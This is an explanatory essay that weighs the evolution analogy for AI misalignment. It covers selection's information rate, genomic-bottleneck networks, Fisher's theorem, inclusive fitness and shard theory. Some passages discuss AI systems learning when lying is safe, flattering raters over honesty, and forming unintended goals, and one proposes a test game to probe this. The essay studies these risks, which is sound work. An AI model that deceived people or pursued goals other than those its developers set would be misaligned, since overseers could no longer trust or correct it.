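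This reasoning comes from Robert Worden, who published it in 1995 and defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). If couples have N offspring on average, the limit is log₂(N/2) bits per generation. Worden counts information in observable traits instead of DNA, so a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Motoo Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) had derived a similar rate from the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces a worse one. Kimura's value for this loss, 0.199, converts to 0.199/ln 2 = 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated a total of about 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago.

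Actual rates may be far below the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises the number of offspring by 20 per cent. Only one animal in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, would have it by chance, so it must evolve in stages. Suppose there are ten stages of 4 bits, each worth a 2 per cent advantage. One animal in 16 has the first stage by chance, and with that advantage the share takes about 130 generations to grow to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the rate is 40/1,300, or about 0.03 bits per generation, even if the right mutations are always available.

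The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction lets a population gain information much faster than asexual reproduction does. In MacKay's model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. If the sites start out random, that number averages G/2 with a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the less fit half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. For 100 million sites, the gain is 4,000 good sites in one generation. Mating then reshuffles the genomes and restores the variation, so the next generation can gain about as much again. Without mating, the gain falls to roughly 1 bit per generation.

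Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so the contributions multiply. But taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking of individuals, so multiplication alone does not refute MacKay. The stronger objection is that many variants help only in combination with particular others.

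Hledík and colleagues settled part of this dispute by proving a general bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what they would be without it. The gain per generation is at most kNC, where N is the population size, k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 for asexual species, and C measures, in bits, how much fitness varies within the population. With 10,000 individuals, k = 2 and C = 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, although Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened. The early limits were lower by a factor of N because they assumed strong selection, which mostly affects how fast a variant spreads rather than whether it spreads at all. Weak selection on many sites is far more efficient. In one simulation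 with multiplicative fitness, a population of 40 individuals, each with 1,000 sites, maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per site.

In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky also tried to calculate how much information selection can protect from mutation. If removing each harmful mutation takes one death, and about one base in 100 million mutates per generation, selection that provides 1 bit of information per generation can maintain only about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes. Computer simulations contradicted this figure. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the least fit individuals carry more harmful mutations than average, so one death can remove several.

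Despite these disagreements, all the estimates imply that selection adds far less information per generation than gradient descent can receive per update. The human brain grew rapidly over about 2 million years, or 80,000 generations of 25 years. In that time, selection would have added 300 bytes at Worden's rate of 0.03 bits per generation, 10 kilobytes at 1 bit, or 6 megabytes at 600 bits. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 10 per cent, seeing that word supplies log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. A batch of a million such words therefore supplies up to 3.3 million bits for a single update, though much of this is repetitive or impossible to learn. The *Deep Differences* page of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is therefore probably right that a network learns more from a thousand batches than selection adds to the genome in a thousand generations. Its statement that selection could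 learn only "a handful" of bits per generation is less secure, since the 2022 bound allows hundreds.

### Networks built from a small genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador introduced the idea of a genomic bottleneck, which is that a small genome limits how much evolution can specify about a much larger brain. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured wiring, which lets them learn quickly. The genome has no room to list every connection, so it must contain a compressed description of the wiring.

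Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built this arrangement from artificial networks. They first trained a large network on a task. They gave each of its neurons a label, standing in for the surface molecules that growing neurons use to recognize one another. A much smaller network, the "genome", took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. They trained this small network to reproduce the large one's weights, then used it to generate a new large network, which could attempt the task without any training of its own.

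A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights. Ten binary digits are enough to label each neuron, so a small network that generates each weight from a pair of labels needs 20 inputs. With 50 hidden units and one output, it has 1,101 parameters, about 900 times fewer than the layer it generates. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the untrained copies sometimes performed nearly as well as the fully trained originals. On the harder problems, the compressed networks were also better at learning new tasks.

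Because gradient descent trained both networks, the experiment tests the bottleneck separately from natural selection. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work closer to evolution, in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass used an evolution strategy to adjust only the probabilities that neurons of different types connect. The resulting networks had some innate ability to control movement.

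A narrow channel can also change which solution a network ends up with. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the compression as a regularizer, which discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared directly trained networks with networks whose weights came from a small generator. The two kinds performed equally well on two tasks, including one that required the network to work out whether a count was odd or even, but the generated weights were far more compressible. Direct training also did not reliably find simpler solutions to easier tasks. Within each module, the weights it found for the easier task were less compressible than those for the harder one.

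### Opposite conclusions from the same difference

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the genome's limited capacity is a reason to discount the human case. Selection can influence motives only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life. In their view, selection therefore has only coarse control over specific motives, which is why the mismatch between people's motives and fitness is unsurprising. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, so they expect a much closer and more predictable relationship between training data and behaviour.

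However, the genome's limited capacity alone cannot explain why humans lack a desire to spread their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues mention spiders that can build webs and monkeys that fear snakes soon after birth, so a genome can specify quite particular behaviour. If the protected part of the human genome could hold 80 books, it has room for one more goal. The harder problem is probably connecting that goal to the right place in the brain. Taste cells for sugar grow in a predictable place, so genes can connect them to a feeling of pleasure. A person's concept of reproduction forms through learning, in connections that the genome did not specify, so genes have no obvious way to attach a desire to it.

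"Granular control" over parameters also depends on how much information the training signal contains. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, a whole answer supplies at most 1 bit, less than a single word can supply in pretraining. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for pretraining than for reinforcement learning, where much of a model's goal-directed behaviour might develop.

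Yudkowsky and Soares think a network's larger capacity makes it less likely to acquire humanlike values, because the genome's small size favoured simple solutions such as genuine friendship and honesty. The genome could not hold a complete guide to lying, and people had to appear honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe, so some came to value honesty for its own sake. A network has room for huge numbers of conversational patterns, including rules about when honesty is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even training AI systems in simulated hunter-gatherer tribes would not produce humanlike values.

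Yudkowsky and Soares's own example of lions weakens the claim about genome size. Lions routinely kill the cubs of rivals, yet a lion's genome is about as large as a human's. The genome's limited capacity therefore does not produce kindness by itself, and the social conditions in which early humans lived must explain much of it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that most evolved species are unlike humans in this respect. They take this as further evidence that the human outcome depended on particular circumstances, which is a separate argument from the one about genome size.

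Yudkowsky and Soares also use the contrast to explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallow. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four operations in sequence, so it can take only about 500 consecutive steps before it must output a piece of text. A model with so much storage and so few steps might rely on a vast collection of fairly shallow patterns. They call this a "wild guess" and already found the models of 2025 less shallow. Models that write out long chains of reasoning can take many more steps, since each piece of text feeds into the next. Yudkowsky and Soares add that natural selection may find deeper tricks in some cases, because it can change how genes build the whole organism, while gradient descent tunes a fixed design.

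Quintin Pope disputes that selection favours simple solutions more than gradient descent does. If both methods trained the same network, Pope would not strongly expect either one to find the simpler solution, and gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simplicity. Pope cites a technique that trains a network of about 30 million parameters while confining its changes to 40 or fewer directions, though ordinary training is much less restricted. Pope thinks the more important difference is that selection shaped a learning process, whereas gradient descent shapes what a network has learned.

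Pope's point about the same network is reasonable, but Yudkowsky's claim is about the bottleneck. The 2026 comparison gives that claim limited support. Weights produced by a small generator were simpler than weights found directly by gradient descent, but the networks were small and the tasks had nothing to do with motives. Also, most of the detail in an adult brain comes from experience rather than the genome, so the bottleneck limits what people are born with much more than what they eventually value.

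### What would decide between them

An experiment could distinguish the two views by training networks on the same task with generators of different sizes. It would keep only the networks that score equally well, then test them in situations where the intended goal and a proxy favor different actions. The task could be a game, based on Yudkowsky's honesty argument, in which players usually gain by telling the truth but can sometimes lie safely. If the argument is right, networks from small generators should stay honest even when lying would benefit them, and networks from larger generators should learn when to lie. Barnett and colleagues should expect directly trained networks to follow the intended rule at least as closely, if the training examples cover it well. The genomic bottleneck experiments measured performance, later learning and compressibility, but did not test which goal a network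 pursued.

The result would probably depend on the goal, because a narrow channel favours whichever successful solution takes the fewest bits to specify, which may not be the intended one. In the maze where every door is red, "reach something red" is probably simpler than "reach a door", so a small generator might make the wrong goal more likely. The same pressure could have given humans both a real attachment to their friends and a taste for sugar that no longer serves reproduction.

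## Theory: whether natural selection has an objective

Some critics also reject the argument's first premise, that natural selection shaped human ancestors by one standard, inclusive genetic fitness. If selection never had a fixed objective, people cannot have departed from it, and their lack of interest in spreading their genes provides little evidence about AI systems, which do have a training objective.

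### Fitness as a measure of selection

These critics argue that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not itself the target of selection. Their example is a hobbyist who breeds peppered moths to be lighter. Suppose one gene with a light and a dark variant sets the colour, and every moth carries two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, so 60 per cent of all copies are light. The hobbyist breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, which makes 80 parents. If each parent passes on 100 copies, the next generation receives 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones, which raises the light share to 67.5 per cent.

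A variant's fitness is the number of copies it leaves per starting copy. The light variant went from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The critics find it strange to say that the hobbyist was optimizing the moths for fitness. The hobbyist wanted light moths, and the two fitness values measure how much that preference helped the light variant. Any other preference would also have given the preferred variant the higher fitness, by definition. The calculation is the same if birds, rather than a person, determine which moths breed.

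In the wild, the favoured trait also changes. Dark moths became common in English cities blackened by soot, and light moths returned once the pollution fell. On this view, selection's target changed from dark colouring to light. The critics therefore compare people's desires with the particular traits that selection favoured, such as the desire to have children and look after them. Most people still have that desire, so the critics see little sign of a mismatch.

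Defenders of the analogy reply that the hobbyist's choice of colour determines which moths are fitter, whereas in the wild nobody chooses a colour and the dark moths spread because birds ate fewer of them. Survival and reproduction explain why selection favoured dark moths at one time and light moths at another, so they are a better candidate for the target than either colour.

The critics' comparison also makes a mismatch almost impossible. Selection favoured a taste for sugar, and people still have it, so by this standard nothing went wrong, even when the taste reduces reproduction. Likewise, an agent that learned to walk to red doors but now walks to other red objects is still doing what its training reinforced. This may make the agent more predictable, but its developers wanted it to reach doors.

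### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The best-known attempt to state what selection improves is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. For a species with separate generations, it says that

ΔₛW̄ = V/W̄

W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and ΔₛW̄ is the part of its change that comes from gene variants becoming more or less common. V is the additive genetic variance in fitness. To find it, one draws the straight line that best predicts fitness from the number of copies of a variant an individual carries, then takes the variance of the predictions. Because V is a variance, it cannot be negative, so ΔₛW̄ cannot be negative either.

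The moths fit the formula exactly. If we count a moth's fitness as its chance of breeding, the three groups have fitnesses of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the mean is 0.8. These values lie on a straight line, so V is the whole variance, 0.36 × 0.2² + 0.48 × 0.05² + 0.16 × 0.3² = 0.03. By the theorem, the mean should rise by 0.03/0.8 = 0.0375, and with random mating it does go from 0.8 to 0.8375. If the hobbyist then switches to preferring dark moths and reverses the three chances, the mean drops at once to 0.6625 and then starts to rise again. Selection raises mean fitness in both periods, but the moths get lighter in the first and darker in the second.

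Early readers thought Fisher's theorem showed that mean fitness never falls. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains that this is true in models with a single gene, random mating, a fixed fitness for each genotype, and fitness differences that come only from survival. It can be false if any of these assumptions fails. In 1972 George Price showed that the theorem concerns only one part of the change in mean fitness. Understood this way, it holds exactly for any number of interacting genes and any pattern of mating, provided that inheritance is Mendelian and there is no mutation.

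*The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) divides the change in mean fitness into three parts. The first is the part given by Fisher's theorem, the second comes from how mating combines variants into new genotypes, and the third comes from changes in the fitness of each genotype. In one example, three genotypes have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the population. Fisher's part is 0.0114 in the first generation, however the organisms mate, but mean fitness rises by 0.0074 if they mate at random and by 0.0220 if they self-fertilize. Grafen argues that Fisher's part is the right measure of selection, since selection was equally strong in both cases.

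### When selection lowers mean fitness

The theorem's weak point is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's fitness depends on how common the trait is. For example, in a population of bushes that produce a lot of fruit, a few plants might grow trunks and shade their neighbours. Growing a trunk takes energy, but a tree among bushes gains more in light and water than it loses. A bush might leave 10 offspring next to another bush and 4 next to a tree, while a tree leaves 12 next to a bush and 7 next to another tree. Trees do better than bushes whatever their neighbours are, so they take over, and mean fitness falls from 10 to 7.

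Suppose that half of the plants are trees, that neighbours are random and that each plant has one parent. Bushes then average 7 offspring and trees 9.5, for a mean of 8.25. In the next generation, trees are 57.6 per cent of the population and the mean is 8.03, a change of −0.22. By Fisher's measure, selection contributed +0.19 to this change. The remaining −0.41 counts as a change in the environment, although the environment changed only because selection had made trees more common.

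Grafen accepts this way of counting because selection acts on the differences that exist now and has no foresight. Birch objects that a measure of selection's effects should include those it has by changing the population. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggests reading the theorem as a claim about selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that this claim is empty in cases like the trees, where selection cannot act without changing the environment.

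Other populations never reach a stable composition. Some bacteria make a toxin together with its antidote, which gives them an advantage while most of their competitors lack the antidote. Once only protected bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, and strains that make only the antidote replace those that make both. Once no strain makes the toxin, making the antidote wastes energy too, and strains that make neither spread. Toxin-makers can then invade again.

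These cases refute the idea that selection steadily increases some quantity for the whole population. But at every step the strain or plant that leaves more offspring becomes more common, so the cases don't rule out that selection has some standard.

### Whether organisms act as if they maximize fitness

Biologists who study animal behaviour usually have a different claim in mind, that each *individual* acts as if it were trying to maximize its own fitness. The trees fit this claim well. A plant surrounded by trees leaves 7 offspring as a tree and 4 as a bush, so each tree is doing the best it can given what the others do, even though all of them would do better if they were all bushes. *Fitness Maximization* (Birch 2017) separates four claims that people tend to confuse, none of which implies any of the others. Two are about the population's mean fitness and two are about individuals. In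 each pair, one claim is about where evolution stops and the other is about which way it moves.

The claims about individuals also have counterexamples. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, people with two copies have a serious blood disease, and people with none lack this resistance. If everyone had one copy, everyone would have the best available genotype, but a quarter of their children would have two copies and a quarter would have none. A population of optimal individuals is therefore unstable, and the stable population always includes people with a worse genotype.

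In his formal Darwinism project, Grafen tries to give the claim about individuals a mathematical basis by connecting the Price equation to the methods economists use to describe rational choice. One result is that every individual has the best available trait if and only if there are no fitness differences for selection to act on and no available alternative that selection would favour. Grafen concludes that theory supports a general expectation of "something close to fitness maximization".

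Birch accepts the proofs but not the conclusion drawn from them. In the sickle-cell case, the conditions in the proofs do not match what biologists mean by a stable population. The proofs also assume that there is no mutation, but complex adaptations could not build up without it.

A more promising defence is the biologist Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory". A population may make several temporary stops, which depend on the details of its genetics, before mutations move it to a final stop where every individual is doing its best. For example, a new variant that protected against malaria in any number of copies, without causing disease, would end the sickle-cell problem. Reaching the final stop takes a long time, and selection pressures have to stay the same throughout. Birch concludes that biologists should look for the conditions under which selection maximizes fitness, then show that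 a particular trait evolved under those conditions.

Human desires might then be one of the temporary stops. If so, they show what selection had produced by a certain point in a changing environment, not what it would have produced if the same pressures had continued for much longer. Developers can keep a training objective fixed for as long as they like, so the human case may exaggerate how far a trained system will end up from its objective.

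### One standard for changing traits

*Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement* (Birch, 2019) may offer the best answer to the moth argument, although it is not about AI. Biologists use fitness both to predict how fast a gene variant will spread and to judge whether a new trait is an improvement. Judging improvement requires a standard that stays the same while selection acts on one trait after another.

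Birch imagines an animal whose behaviour evolves in three stages. Selection first improves what the animal does for itself, then increases the help it gives to relatives, and finally lets it give that help with less harm to its own reproduction. The animal's own number of offspring is the wrong standard for the second stage, because helping relatives reduces it. Inclusive fitness is the right standard in all three stages, so a single standard can apply even though the favoured trait keeps changing.

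This defence has limits, because inclusive fitness assumes that the effects of different individuals' actions simply add up. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of Inclusive Fitness*, argue that this assumption is false for most evolutionary processes. For instance, an animal that gives an alarm call reveals its own position, so it benefits less from others' calls.

Birch agrees that the assumption is rarely exact but points out that the error is tiny when mutations have small effects. If a mutant calls 1 percentage point more often than other animals, the direct harms and benefits are proportional to 0.01, while the interaction between two such mutants is proportional to 0.01², or 0.0001. But Birch says that having a standard for improvement does not mean that species come close to meeting it.

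A related reply from the debate about AI uses fur as an example. When animals move from a cold region to a warm one, selection first favours long fur and then short fur. But it favours the rule "grow long fur in the cold and short fur otherwise" the whole time, and some animals do follow such a rule. In principle, one could write out fitness as an enormous list of rules like this, but no genome could hold the list, and mutation would ruin the parts that a species was not using. On this account, animals have a handful of specific drives because complicated rules are hard to encode and preserve, not because selection's target changed.

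If this is right, a fixed objective does not remove the problem for AI, because many rules can fit the same training data.

### Traits and DNA molecules

Some critics say the argument also misdescribes what selection favours. "Gene" can mean an inherited unit that affects a trait, or it can mean a stretch of DNA. If selection favoured making as many copies of a DNA molecule as possible, we would expect animals to pack extra copies of their genome into every cell, since DNA takes few resources to make. They generally don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. An organism that filled itself with DNA but had no offspring would fail by the standard of natural selection.

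On this view, the trait is what spreads, through new individuals who have it. The critics infer that people are closer to the standard than the argument suggests, because many want there to be future people who resemble them, even if few want more copies of a molecule. The critics also argue that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today, because people pursuing other goals built the farms and industries that support billions.

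The biological point is correct, apart from exceptions such as viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome. But it weakens the analogy less than the critics suppose, because inclusive genetic fitness already counts offspring and relatives, not molecules. Wanting humanity to continue is also different from wanting one's own traits to become more common than other people's. The suggestion about industry is hard to test, since nobody can observe the humans who would have evolved with a stronger drive.

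### Whether training has a fixed objective

The moth argument depends on the assumption that training differs from natural selection because developers keep the objective constant. For example, someone who trains a network to classify pictures does not start rewarding wrong answers halfway through. Some critics infer that an AI system should be *more* likely to pursue what its training selected for than a human is to pursue what natural selection favored.

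Defenders answer that many kinds of training are less constant than this. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beats weak players earns reward early in training, but stops earning it once every version has learned the defence. The critics object that the reward never changed, because AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning. The bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, and then for losing.

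However, the objection relies on a comparison between different levels. Making a toxin corresponds to a tactic, and leaving more descendants corresponds to winning. The standards for toxins and tactics both changed, but the standards of leaving descendants and winning stayed the same.

The update rule of a simple reinforcement-learning method makes the similarity clearer. In the method called REINFORCE, the change in the parameters after one answer is

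Δθ = αR∇log π

Here α is the step size, R is the reward and π is the probability that the model gave to its answer. The reward only multiplies the update, so if an answer gets twice the reward, the model's parameters move twice as far towards giving it again. Some researchers therefore say that reward measures the strength of an update and is not the target of training. The critics say almost exactly the same about fitness.

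But when we average this update over all the answers the model might give, it points in a direction that increases expected reward. With a fixed reward and a fixed set of tasks, training thus tends to increase a particular quantity, whereas natural selection does so only under special conditions. Training can also lose this property when several systems learn by competing. In a game that one player wins and the other loses, the average score of all players stays at zero however skilled they become. Grafen simulated a population of fixed size in which aggressive and peaceful animals compete. Fitness relative to the average had a mean of 1 in every generation, because the change in competition exactly cancelled the gain from selection, which was 0.0017 in the first generation.

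The difference in stability therefore exists in pretraining and much of reinforcement learning, but it may not matter much for inner misalignment. A changing target can produce a mixture of drives, but so can a constant target with several equally good proxies, such as the reward in the red-door maze.

Critics also point out that natural selection has no goals. Gradient descent has none either, since it is only a calculation. The people who run it do have goals, and they choose a training objective they hope will serve those goals. Nobody chose an objective for human evolution, so it cannot illustrate a badly chosen one. It can at most illustrate a system that fails to adopt the standard that shaped it.

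### Whether the learner can represent the target

Even if selection had a single standard, early humans could not have known what it was. *Thou Art Godshatter* says that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Some critics consider this the main reason the human case tells us nothing about AI.

They argue that selection could have produced a desire for fitness only if three conditions held. First, people would have had to think about fitness at least occasionally and use the idea in their plans. Second, those plans would have had to leave them with more descendants than other people had. Third, some gene variants would have had to make such thinking more common. The first condition failed, so selection could only adjust what people found rewarding, such as sweetness, sex and the company of children. It would have been an enormous coincidence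 if those rewards had also made people value fitness once scientists had described it.

Language models, by contrast, learn about kindness and human values in pretraining, so later training can strengthen behaviour that already draws on those concepts.

The critics are asking what selection could have done if the concept of inclusive fitness had existed while human desires were evolving. The biologist William Hamilton defined it in 1964, only two or three generations ago, which is far too recent for selection to have attached a desire to it. A common response is that knowing about a goal does not make anyone care about it, since plenty of people understand inclusive fitness and still want ice cream. This misses the critics' point because those people's desires evolved before the concept existed.

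The better reply is that early humans, who had no concept of genes, could still tell whether they had grandchildren and roughly how many. A desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have tracked fitness much more closely than a taste for sugar does, yet selection did not make it people's dominant aim. Many people would like a couple of grandchildren, but few would be happier with a hundred, and comfort, curiosity and status usually have more influence on what people do each day. The lack of a concept of genes therefore cannot fully explain why fitness is not people's main goal.

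The critics can answer that people do have some desire for grandchildren, and that their other two conditions may have failed. People who planned their whole lives around grandchildren might have planned badly, and genes may have had no simple way to strengthen that one desire. Defenders mention similar possibilities, and some of them apply to AI more than others:

- Planning for distant descendants is expensive, as with the child and the stubbed toe, so direct drives may have worked better. AI systems also have limited computation for planning, though this matters less as they improve.
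- Selection modifies what already exists, and drives for food and sex are much older than reasoning. Training may also reuse whatever a network has already learned.
- Genes cannot easily attach a desire to a learned concept, an obstacle that is much smaller for gradient descent. It could grow again if future systems do more of their learning after training.

The third explanation supports the critics, while the first two partly support the defenders. Nobody knows how much each explanation contributed, so the grandchildren example weakens the argument from missing concepts but does not refute it.

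Even if a model has the right concept, training may reinforce a different one. A language model's training text covers honesty, but also flattery and how people pass tests. If raters reward an answer that is both honest and pleasing, the update can strengthen the model's tendency to be honest, its tendency to please, or both. To separate the two, developers need examples in which the honest answer is unwelcome but still earns the higher reward.

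## Theory: whether training resembles evolution or learning within a lifetime

People who compare gradient descent with natural selection treat a network's weights as the counterpart of a genome. Many critics think the weights are more like the connections in a brain, which change as a person learns. If the critics are right, the best biological evidence about AI comes from how people and animals learn within their lifetimes rather than from human evolution.

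### Three levels of a learning system

Pope divides every learning system, human or artificial, into three levels.

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connectome, the pattern of connections between neurons | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations, the numbers a network computes from its current input |

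Natural selection changes the top level. A gene variant can make sweet food more rewarding, but a woman who learns to fear a particular river does not pass that fear on in her genes. Gradient descent changes the middle level by adjusting the weights that hold a model's knowledge and habits, and it leaves the training code unchanged. On this view, a trained network corresponds to a grown person rather than an evolved species. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that nobody trains AI by running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small change to the set-up.

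The levels are less separate in animals than they appear in the table. Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies in compressed form, so natural selection also shapes at least the outline of the middle level.

Pope also has practical reasons for preferring evidence from human learning. Billions of people have grown up with slightly different brains and very different experiences, while the human species evolved only once. Researchers can also watch people learn today, but they know little about selection pressures hundreds of thousands of years ago. Pope once estimated that human learning should supply about 60 per cent of our evidence on how a system's values relate to its training, and evolution about 4 per cent. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

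Defenders of the evolutionary argument reply that the human case shows a mismatch is possible, regardless of the level at which selection acted. That is correct, but the level matters for the stronger conclusions, which depend on how goals form, because gradient descent, unlike natural selection, directly changes whatever produces the behaviour.

### Who designs the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made a related case in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work out unfamiliar problems in any field, as people can. Byrnes says the comparison with evolution has three ingredients:

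- An automatic outer process searches for an inner algorithm.
- The outer process does most of the design work, so people can't explain how the inner algorithm operates.
- The inner algorithm is intelligent on its own. A person can answer a hard question without first waiting for a few more generations of evolution.

Byrnes did not expect AGI to have all three. In the comparison he prefers, the genome corresponds to code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and an adult corresponds to the trained system. The comparison leaves out evolution because engineers do the designing.

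One of Byrnes's reasons is that automatic search has to run its candidates a huge number of times, so it suits programs that run quickly but are too complicated for people to write. A program that labels photographs, for example, can run thousands of times a second, and it has to capture a great deal of detail about the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may occupy a supercomputer for weeks in a single run, but its principles are few and simple enough for people to work out. As of 2021, people rather than automatic search had invented all the well-known learning algorithms, and Byrnes expected this to continue.

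Language models fit the three ingredients better than this argument suggests. People wrote the training algorithm, but nobody designed the mechanism that gradient descent produced for picking up a new task from a few examples in a conversation. Developers usually freeze the weights before release, so the released model runs without the outer process. Byrnes doubted that this kind of learning would be enough when he considered GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When a person works on a problem for ten minutes, what they learn in the first five changes their brain and helps them in the next five. A model with frozen weights has to keep its new ideas in the text it is working on. Models that write out long chains of reasoning have shown that they can make considerable progress on problems this way.

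### Rival mappings

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in most of that ability. A network begins with random weights and needs some other way to reach a useful starting point. Imitating internet text is the method engineers know how to use.

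Patel objected that evolution provides an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but answered that pretraining both stores facts and builds general abilities such as in-context learning, in which a model adapts to patterns in the text it is processing without any change to its weights. He suspects that models rely too much on the stored facts and would be better with fewer.

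Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Pretraining is slow and uses far more text than any person reads. Fine-tuning a model on one skill can also ruin its performance on another, whereas people's skills fade gradually. In-context learning is more like human learning because it is fast and works from an explanation or a few examples.

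Patel compared how much data a model stores per token (a word or word fragment) when it learns from pretraining and when it learns within a conversation. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the size of its weights divided by that number is about 0.07 bits per token. During a conversation, it stores about 320 kilobytes of temporary data per token, 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not useful learning, but they help explain why a model can discuss a chapter in front of it much better than one it saw in pretraining.

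Others compare evolution to the whole field of AI research. Researchers try different network designs, training methods and rewards, keep what works, and use it to train the next network. The table compares all these processes by what they change, what carries over from one step to the next, and what starts over.

| Process | What changes | What carries over | What starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
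| Natural selection | Genomes in a population | Gene variants | Every brain, at each birth |
| Within-lifetime learning | Connections in one brain | Knowledge, skills and values | Only momentary brain activity |
| Gradient descent | One network's weights | Knowledge, skills and any goals | Only activations |
| In-context learning | Activations | Whatever the model has picked up from the text so far | Everything, in each new conversation |
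| AI research | Training code, data and rewards | Methods that worked | The weights of most new models |

In these respects, gradient descent is closest to learning within a lifetime, because it keeps changing the same network, which mostly retains what it learned from earlier batches. AI research is the closest match for natural selection, because methods carry over from one network to the next, while the weights usually start out random. One difference is that researchers inspect failures, which nobody did in natural selection.

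Buckman's pairing fits well in that a model begins each conversation without memories of earlier ones, much as a child is born without its parents' memories. It fits less well in that a genome passes on far less information than a large network's weights do. Buckman acknowledges this problem and adds that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a baby.

Whether training more closely resembles evolution or learning within a lifetime may depend on how people use the system. In a short conversation, a model mostly acts on tendencies already in its weights, so the training that produced them is what matters. If a system works and learns for months after its release, it could form new aims. Its developers would then have shaped a learner without seeing the aims it later formed, which would make training much closer to natural selection.

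### Reward circuits and human values

People can also use the comparison with lifetime learning to make predictions about AI, because the brain has something like the reward in reinforcement learning. Circuits deep in the brain, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, respond to things like pain, or food when a person is hungry. Their signals strengthen or weaken the thoughts and actions that came before.

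Most people do not try to get as much reward signal as they can, as they would if learners always came to want their reward. Pope imagines a button that would give someone the greatest possible reward signal but kill a beloved family member, and expects most people would refuse to press it.

The AI researcher Alex Turner offered an explanation in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. In the REINFORCE formula, for example, reward only multiplies the update. Someone who has never taken cocaine has never had cocaine-seeking thoughts strengthened this way, so knowing that the drug would produce a strong reward signal does not by itself make them crave it. Under this explanation, a system that often thought about its reward while earning it could still learn to want reward.

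Turner and Pope developed this idea into shard theory, which holds that a person's values consist of many learned tendencies, or "shards", each of which becomes active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. Suppose a girl grows up with a friendly dog. She has thousands of small rewarding experiences while thinking about the dog, and gradually comes to care about it and then about dogs in general. As an adult she may oppose a law that would harm dogs, even if she would never meet the dogs affected. Pope thinks such a person would be very unlikely to wipe out dogs even if she gained enormous power.

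If networks learn in a similar way, a model's goals should largely reflect the situations in which it earned reward. Pope finds this more encouraging than the evolutionary comparison, since developers can choose those situations. But it does not show that inner misalignment is rare. A person who refuses to press the button pursues something other than what the reward circuits reinforce, and Pope agrees that people are misaligned in this sense. We approve of the refusal because we share the person's values, but a developer whose system came to value something other than its reward could not be sure of sharing the system's values.

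Human values also depend heavily on upbringing. People with similar reward circuits adopt different religions and fashions, and some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. The circuits matter too, and Pope agreed with a critic that a snake with human-level intelligence raised in human society would probably learn very different values from a person with the same experiences. Developers who hope to reproduce human values would therefore have to get both the reward and the experiences right.

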